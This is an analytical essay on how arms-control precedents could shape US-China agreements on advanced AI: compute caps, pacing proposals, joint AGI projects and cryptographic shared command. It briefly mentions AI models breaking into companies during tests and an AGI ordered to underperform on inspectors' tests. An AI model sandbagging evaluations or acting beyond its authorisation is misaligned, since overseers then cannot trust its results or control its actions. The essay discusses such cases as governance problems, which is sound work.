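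The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to the US government, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in 2008. Washington made the accusation public in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The treaty set up a commission for disputes but specified no penalty for violations. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. Even so, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaty among those that made relations between East and West steadier and more predictable.

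States with AGI could borrow several of these methods, including declared sites, short-notice visits and measurements limited to one narrow question. They could not adopt the ban itself if they had already decided to keep their AGIs. Deleting a model is also less conclusive than crushing a missile, because inspectors who watch a technician delete the weights cannot know whether someone has kept a copy.

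### Buying time in Iran

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the closest precedent for a treaty designed around breakout time. For Iran, the term meant only the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, that was two or three months. The other parties (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, with the European Union) wanted at least a year, and they chose the technical limits to meet that target. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, kept no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and enriched it to no more than 3.67%, compared with the roughly 90% needed for a weapon.

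The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored Iran's enrichment plants continuously, and could enter other suspicious sites within 24 days if Iran objected. The penalty was unusually strong because any of the main parties could restore UN sanctions after 30 days, and no other power could veto this. On paper, the other parties could get into a site and restore sanctions in 54 days, and still have about ten months before Iran had enough material for a bomb.

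The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the deal broke down because the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021, which eventually cut its breakout time to less than two weeks. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, and that September Britain, France and Germany used their right to bring back UN sanctions. A US war with Iran followed. In September 2026 ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that shipping in the Strait of Hormuz was still much reduced.

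The Iran nuclear deal was well designed in one important respect, because it was based on how long the other parties would need to respond. That would be hard to copy in an AI agreement. Nobody can yet calculate how long a state with a given number of chips would need to gain a decisive advantage, whereas physicists can calculate how fast a centrifuge enriches uranium. Iran was also a middling power facing six stronger ones, and could not punish the United States for leaving. China could do much more, so an American government might think harder before abandoning an agreement with Beijing. Each country would still be taking a risk if it relied on the other's next leader to keep the agreement.

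### What the United States and China have agreed about AI

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less on AI than any of these treaties contained. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so they probably gave up little by making the promise.

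During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' official texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI". A treaty would need one definition, though the difference here may be a matter of taste. ABC News reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

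*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what notice each side would give the other. Two months later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). These gaps matter because the break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026 were the kind of event such a channel might handle. If an American model broke into a Chinese company during a test, Washington would have to decide whether that was serious enough to report, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered it.

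US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American voice on these talks. In a speech on November 10, he said the dialogue would also cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

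The broader of those two phrases would bar a ship's defenses from firing on an incoming missile without a person's approval. The narrower one would allow it, and would let each government decide for itself which actions were major. It is also unclear what counts as involvement. An officer who studies a plan for an hour is involved, and one who has five seconds to press a button may be too. Compliance would also be hard to check.

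The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention a military rule. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a financial news site reporting the interview second-hand, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

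The contrast with the older agreements is stark:

| Agreement | Definition of what it covers | Right to inspect | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tonnage and gun size | None | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Purpose and quantity | None | Complaint to the Security Council |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missile range | Yes, until 2001 | None |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Uranium and centrifuge limits | Yes | Return of UN sanctions |
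| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | None | None | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | None for "incident" | None | None announced |
| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce as the issues left for that meeting. The G20 as a whole seems unlikely to produce rules on AI. Stan reports that the United States has asked it not to govern the technology. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, described an American effort to strip the summit's agenda of substance.

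In November 2026, after more than a decade of United Nations talks in Geneva, other governments agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, but the talks could at least produce the definitions that the Shenzhen understanding lacks.

### Do weak steps lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of small steps have some good precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. In 1986 the Soviet Union accepted the Stockholm Document, which let other countries inspect military exercises on its territory at short notice. American inspectors first used that right in August 1987, and four months later the two countries signed the INF Treaty, whose inspections went much further.

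Regular meetings could plausibly help rivals reach agreements, because officials learn what the other side is worried about and can settle technical questions before a crisis makes them political. If Washington and Beijing compared how they test models, they might develop shared measures of capability, and they could hardly agree on a cap without those. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that the September summit's emphasis on regular contact between officials suggested an effort to make stability last.

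In a 2021 article for War on the Rocks, a website on defense policy, Naomi Egel and Jane Vaynman argued that rivals can agree on arms control in tense times as well as calm ones. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a later book by Vaynman, political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can also open the way to a deal. This may explain the Stockholm example. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, so perhaps a new leader produced both agreements and the smaller one did little to cause the larger.

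Trump's position has shifted a little. On the eve of the September summit he wrote that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Eight weeks later he was talking about minimum guardrails. Some AI industry leaders, including Amodei, are pressing governments to coordinate.

Much of the record supports the opposite view. The Biological Weapons Convention has operated for half a century without inspectors. Military channels that either side can ignore are least dependable in a crisis, when both sides need them most. China suspended several channels with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

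Weak agreements can also do harm. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington becomes so attached to the process that it hesitates to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States remained a party for five years after publicly accusing Russia of cheating. But the argument does not fit the Iran deal, which the United States left while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

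The main obstacle now may be that neither government wants anything stronger. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before it is worth asking how to enforce one. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has said that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. If so, it was easy to accept because it did not limit that competition, and it is weak evidence of whether they would accept an agreement that did.

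Small agreements also take time to lead to larger ones. Twenty-four years passed between the hotline and the INF Treaty. If AI has already begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei says it has, the United States and China may have only a few years to get from an incident channel to inspections.

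## How would a cap on AI capabilities work?

A capability cap would be meant to limit AI the way tonnage limits restricted battleships. The parties would agree on a maximum for something large enough to be counted, and monitor one another for cheating. In proposals, this is usually training compute.

### Why the limit is on compute

Compute is a proxy for capabilities, which are what the parties care about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would rather limit what an AI system can do. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so inspectors would detect a violation only after the forbidden model existed, when its owner might already have copied the weights. A controller could also order its obedient AGI to do badly on the inspectors' tests.

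The parties can calculate a training run's compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and the running time. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) and about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have run can therefore calculate the most compute that anyone could have used for training there.

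Arms control has used substitutes like this before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The limit made it harder to develop bigger warheads, and neither side had to show its warheads to the other.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty has fifteen articles and would stay in force, possibly for decades, until the parties were satisfied that they could build superintelligence safely.

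Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs daily operations. Scher and colleagues think both countries are essential. They estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused but nothing restrained the rest of the world.

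The limits on training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report of the code, data and expected compute; approved techniques only; written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
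| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues set the maximum low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and to leave a margin for better training methods.

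States would also have to account for their chips. Within 120 days, each state would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into a declared facility. Each would give the technical body a register of its chips' locations, types and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models under supervision. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onward. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement, which would give those states a reason to join.

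A ban on large training runs would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to do more with small ones. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and techniques for training a model across scattered sites that inspectors might miss. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

If one party suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party with credible evidence could also take Protective Actions by itself as a last resort. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it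 would stop, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate if it met the draft's conditions.

The council is the weakest part of this design. It decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that it had itself broken the rules, or a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. The Iran nuclear deal avoided this problem by letting any of the main parties restore UN sanctions without the others being able to veto the move. Under the MIRI draft, if one of the two great powers cheated, the other would have to resort to sanctions, sabotage or force.

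To leave the draft treaty, a state would have to give twelve months' notice and, within that time, remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A great power leaving to build a stronger AGI would probably not give up its chips first. The draft's commentary mentions firmer methods, including switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, but the treaty does not include them.

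Leaving the chips in place also shortens the breakout time. At half speed, a data center with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in under three hours. A run a hundred times larger would take about 12 days, and a run a thousand times larger about four months. A state that expelled the inspectors could therefore finish a large forbidden model long before any sanctions took effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this concern and say that a country without existing chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to build what it needed. They still chose to keep the chips because they think monitoring can work and do not want to lose the benefits of today's AI.

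They concluded that the agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it then, but that new capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. They also said the political will did not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes a gradual path to the agreement, beginning with joint promises, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026 would be an early step on that path.

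### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

A training run of a given size produces a more capable model each year, because researchers find better algorithms and data. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP allows a model that would take 10<sup>24</sup> × *g<sup>t</sup>* FLOP to train with today's methods. If efficiency triples every year, the limit allows the equivalent of 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after three years, nearly seven times what was used to train DeepSeek-R1.

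Scher and colleagues take the figure of three from a March 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The plausible range was wide, from five to 14 months, or an annual improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The study covered language models only up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so the current rate could be quite different.

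Automated research could push the rate higher. Finding a better algorithm involves proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI systems can now do much of this. Suppose they doubled the pace of discovery, so that each year brought two years' worth of progress. An annual improvement of three times would become nine. The table shows how much compute, at today's efficiency, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would then be worth:

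| Annual gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 times | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 5.3 times | 5.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 9 times (3 times, with research twice as fast) | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

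It is not yet clear how much automation has raised the rate of AI progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reviewed the evidence in 2026. In one open-ended project on AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar time budget improved it by 23%. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its recent Mythos models have put AI on a steeper path, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August 2026. Amodei dates the acceleration to roughly that summer, so Epoch may have measured too early to detect it. IFP also notes that full automation might only maintain the current rate, for instance if developers run short of useful data.

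Averages can also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself. That equals almost two years of ordinary progress, and the next such discovery could come with little warning.

### Lowering the limit or restricting research

One way to keep the cap effective as methods improve is to lower the compute thresholds. In the MIRI draft, a technical body would test permitted models to see what a given amount of compute could now produce. Its director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A state that benefited from the weakening cap could therefore refuse to approve the change.

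The bigger drawback is that the rules would soon reach ordinary people. If efficiency triples every year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored must shrink to a third of its size every year. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the parties would have to monitor home computers after about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.

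They therefore rely on restricting research, which would slow the erosion itself. This also has a serious drawback, because it would stop scientists from studying and publishing ideas that are legal today. The nearest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and courts have not settled whether that law is constitutional. Forbidden work would also be hard to distinguish from permitted work, since a better way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one.

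To check compliance, governments would monitor people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers would get asylum. Scher and colleagues expect these measures to expose large secret efforts but admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

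Automated research weakens these methods further. If obedient AI systems did most of the research, a secret program would need far fewer scientists, and the systems would not report their own government unless someone told them to. The parties would have to monitor what AI systems were working on, which is much harder than counting chips.

### Pacing progress instead of stopping it

Other proposals would slow AI down without halting it, which their supporters call pacing. This approach became prominent in late July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The total later passed 1,300.

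In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown that governments might want later. States would work together on verification technology and institutions but would not commit to any limit.

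IFP considers the term vague and suggests a more specific plan. The US government, with advice from companies and outside experts, would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into applying existing AI more widely, or into making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP does not think the evidence yet justifies carrying out this plan.

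IFP wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of checking compliance. It also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give Washington more leverage. Those controls might give China a reason to bargain, but they could also lead Beijing to see the guidelines as another way of keeping it behind.

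Amodei published a three-step plan for pacing in September 2026. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, is the only one that would involve a deal between rivals. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

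In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further in November and proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait before using a new model for research on its successors. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) says the legal wait would be up to 90 days. Anthropic will begin with 14 days as an experiment, and it has postponed the main training of its next model until January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time.

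A fixed wait slows progress proportionally more as research gets faster. If a new model takes six months to build, 14 days adds only about 8% to the cycle. If AI cut the building time to a week, the same wait would triple the cycle. The 14-day wait would also limit self-improvement, since at most 26 models a year could each help build the next. A 90-day wait would allow only four. But older models could continue the research during the wait, and the rule does not limit how large each improvement may be.

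Critics consider this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the plan to a driver slowing down slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon when they ought to stop. If six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes they might, 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks in total, whereas 90-day waits would add about a year and a half.

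Amodei calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers those who fear falling behind China by saying that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This argument may persuade Washington, but it gives Beijing little reason to slow down unless Beijing also fears losing control of AI.

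A waiting period would also be harder to verify between governments than a compute limit. Inspectors would need to know when a state had finished training a model and what the model was doing during the wait. They would probably need something like the access Amodei wants for evaluators, which few governments would give a rival's inspectors inside a national AGI project.

The parties could instead set the pace through compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. With efficiency also improving threefold a year, this was equivalent to compute growing 12- to 15-fold a year at constant efficiency. Freezing compute would reduce that growth to threefold, so a fixed cap without research limits would slow progress without stopping it. If the parties wanted slightly faster progress, they could raise the cap on an agreed schedule,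 and inspectors could still check compliance by counting chips.

### A cap among states that already have AGI

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to take effect before anyone has an AGI that can automate AI research. States that already control such systems would get much less from it.

The draft limits new training but does not require anyone to delete an existing model. Whoever had the best AGI on the day the agreement took effect would keep it, and the others could not legally train an equal. That would give every government a reason to finish its largest training run before signing. Something similar happened at the Washington naval conference, where Japan insisted on keeping the battleship *Mutsu*, which the other powers considered unfinished. To restore the balance, the United States kept two more battleships and Britain gained the right to build two.

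At present the freeze would probably favor the United States. In December 2025, Chhabra testified that the United States led at the frontier and that China lagged meaningfully only in compute. China would be agreeing to stay behind. But the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train better models and widen the gap, and Scher and colleagues list ceding the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Each side could therefore see the cap as a concession to the other, which would make it harder to negotiate.

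Under a freeze on training, a state could still gain power by running more copies of its existing AGI. If it doubled its stock of suitable chips every year, it could run 32 times as many copies after five years. Those copies could look for weaknesses in foreign networks, design weapons or manage factories. Banning large training runs might speed this up, because the chips that would have trained new models could run existing ones instead. IFP's version of pacing would deliberately encourage this shift to spread the benefits of AI. Between rival governments, it could lead to an arms race over who can run the most copies.

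Existing models can also become more capable without further training. Many give better answers when given more computing time, and users sometimes discover instructions that bring out unexpected abilities. The MIRI draft would have the technical body watch for such discoveries, but its training limits would not stop anyone from using them.

The copies could also carry out the research that erodes the cap. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI development just by running, the parties must control how states use it as well as how they train it. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously have that ability, but IFP's evidence suggests this judgment is becoming outdated. They warn that as AI advances, checking its permitted uses could become much more expensive or impossible.

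States with AGI might therefore need to limit how many chips each may own, as well as the size of training runs. The MIRI draft takes a step in this direction by letting the council cap the annual production of AI chips. Just as a limit on total tonnage restricts a whole fleet rather than individual ships, a limit on chips would restrict how many copies of its AGI a state could run, whatever the copies were ordered to do. It would harm the economy far more than a limit on training, because the same chips would by then be doing much of each country's ordinary work.

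The parties would also have to agree on each state's share. Equal shares would require the United States to give up a large advantage in hardware, while shares based on current holdings would lock China into second place. Japan accepted a smaller share than the United States in the 1922 naval treaty but later withdrew from it.

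## Could rival states build AGI together?

Under a cap, each state keeps its own AGI, so the others still have to worry about what orders it might receive. If the parties instead built one AGI together and nobody had another, this worry would in principle disappear, and so would the race to build AGI first. In 1946 the United States proposed something similar for atomic energy, although it was then the only country with atomic bombs.

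### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the plan to a March 1946 government report that drew on the work of physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts. The experts doubted that inspections alone could keep states from making atomic bombs. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use, while countries kept their own power stations. The authority would spread its plants among nations so that no country would be left with nothing if the arrangement collapsed.

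Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN that June. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the original report relied more on openness and cooperation than on quick punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no country could veto in the Security Council. His plan would start with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities, before the United States had given up much. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying all bombs first, within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

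The veto received most of the attention but probably mattered least. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction was war, and a Security Council veto could not stop other countries from fighting. The order of steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. A survey of Soviet plants would also have given American bombers a list of targets. Gromyko's timetable would have required the United States to disarm before anyone knew whether inspections worked.

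In December 1946, ten delegations voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better diplomacy probably would not have saved the plan, though a deal might have been easier to reach if the two sides had been equally strong.

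The most hopeful lesson for AI is that a radical plan can become official policy when a technology frightens people enough. The United States and China are also closer to parity in AI than the superpowers were in atomic weapons in 1946. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having, so a state has more reason to hold something back. In 1946, governments controlled atomic technology, and it was used in only a few places. Private companies build most AI, and much of the economy already uses it, so an AGI authority would have to take over the leading part of a huge industry.

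### Modern designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most direct successor to the 1946 plan. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would start by making systems about as capable as existing ones but provably safe, and move on to stronger ones only if that worked. Its first products would be scientific advances such as new medicines, which it could share with every member at little cost. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting it in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. They do not say how members would vote, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to it.

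Other proposals are named after CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. According to GCSP, a Geneva security institute, the scientist Gary Marcus publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under that label, with aims ranging from testing models to building them. The version in Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) resembles MAGIC, with one facility for the largest training runs and a separate agency to monitor everyone else. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* describes a European project open to like-minded countries. It might help Europe compete, but the United States and China would still have their own AGIs.

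CERN is an awkward model for a joint AGI project, which would have great military value. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. It has also struggled to keep rivals together, and ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends a different precedent. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States about 60%, but important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. To prevent deadlock, the threshold for some of these decisions fell to 8.5% from other members after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply that without any European votes. The American share was later capped at 40%. The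 Soviet Union stayed out and launched a much smaller rival system in 1971.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for a joint project. Nine countries would found the project, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. China could join later by buying a stake. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whom it should be loyal to, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

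| Model | Members | Rival projects | Votes | Location | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (proposed) | Open to all states | Banned | Not specified | A neutral country | Shared among members |
| CERN | Mostly European states | Allowed | One per member | French-Swiss border | Published research |
| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States and allies at first | Not allowed | Weighted by use | Members owned their ground stations | Service, profits and technical data |
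| Intelsat for AGI (proposed) | Nine founders; others can buy in | Large training runs need permission | Weighted by investment | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Profits, with 10% of shares reserved for countries that keep the rules |

The Forethought proposal would offer Beijing little. The founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. Even if China bought every share on sale, it would hold at most 33%, and the founders could outvote it whenever they agreed. China would probably see this as an American AGI with foreign investors. Forethought chose these shares because it doubts the United States would accept anything less favorable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes an American-led partnership of allies.

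The clearest government response has come from Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a CERN for AI, and members of her team were assigned to create it, according to Reddel and Pataki in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. GCSP says that InvestAI, the European Union's program of public investment in AI, also draws on the comparison with CERN. But paying for European computing does not stop anyone else from building AGI.

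Washington and Beijing have talked more about rules than about joint development. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said the two had agreed to some "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Two months before that meeting, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. There is some interest within the industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

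### Whose orders would a shared AGI follow?

An obedient AGI needs a controller, and in a joint project several parties could fill that role. Forethought expects the project's governing board to have the final say by default. Rival governments would want a stronger guarantee than a vote, because whoever operates the computers could ignore the board.

One solution is shared command, in which each of *n* governments holds a secret digital key and the system accepts an order only if at least *k* of them have approved it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 pieces reveal nothing. When *k* is 2, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party receives a different point on the line. Any two parties can draw the line from their points, but one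 party alone can't find the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Governments could use this method to lock the AGI's weights, and a related kind of digital signature to approve orders.

The choice of *k* determines who is really in charge. Any *k* governments can command the system, any *n* − *k* + 1 can block an order, and up to *n* − *k* can find the system turned against them. The last column below assumes, purely for illustration, that each government independently approves 70% of the orders that anyone proposes:

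| Keys needed | Governments needed to block an order | Governments the others could target | Orders that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 | 49% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 78% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 34% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | Up to 3 | 73% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 0 | 4% |

If every order required two keys out of two, the United States and China would be safe from each other's orders, but either could halt the whole project. If orders required two keys out of three, work could continue without one government's consent, but any two governments could turn the AGI on the third. No other number of keys solves this, because a government has a veto if its consent is required, and the others can use the system against it if it is not. This revives the 1946 dispute over the veto. A veto then could not have kept other countries from using their own weapons, but it would matter a great deal here because the shared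 AGI would be the only one.

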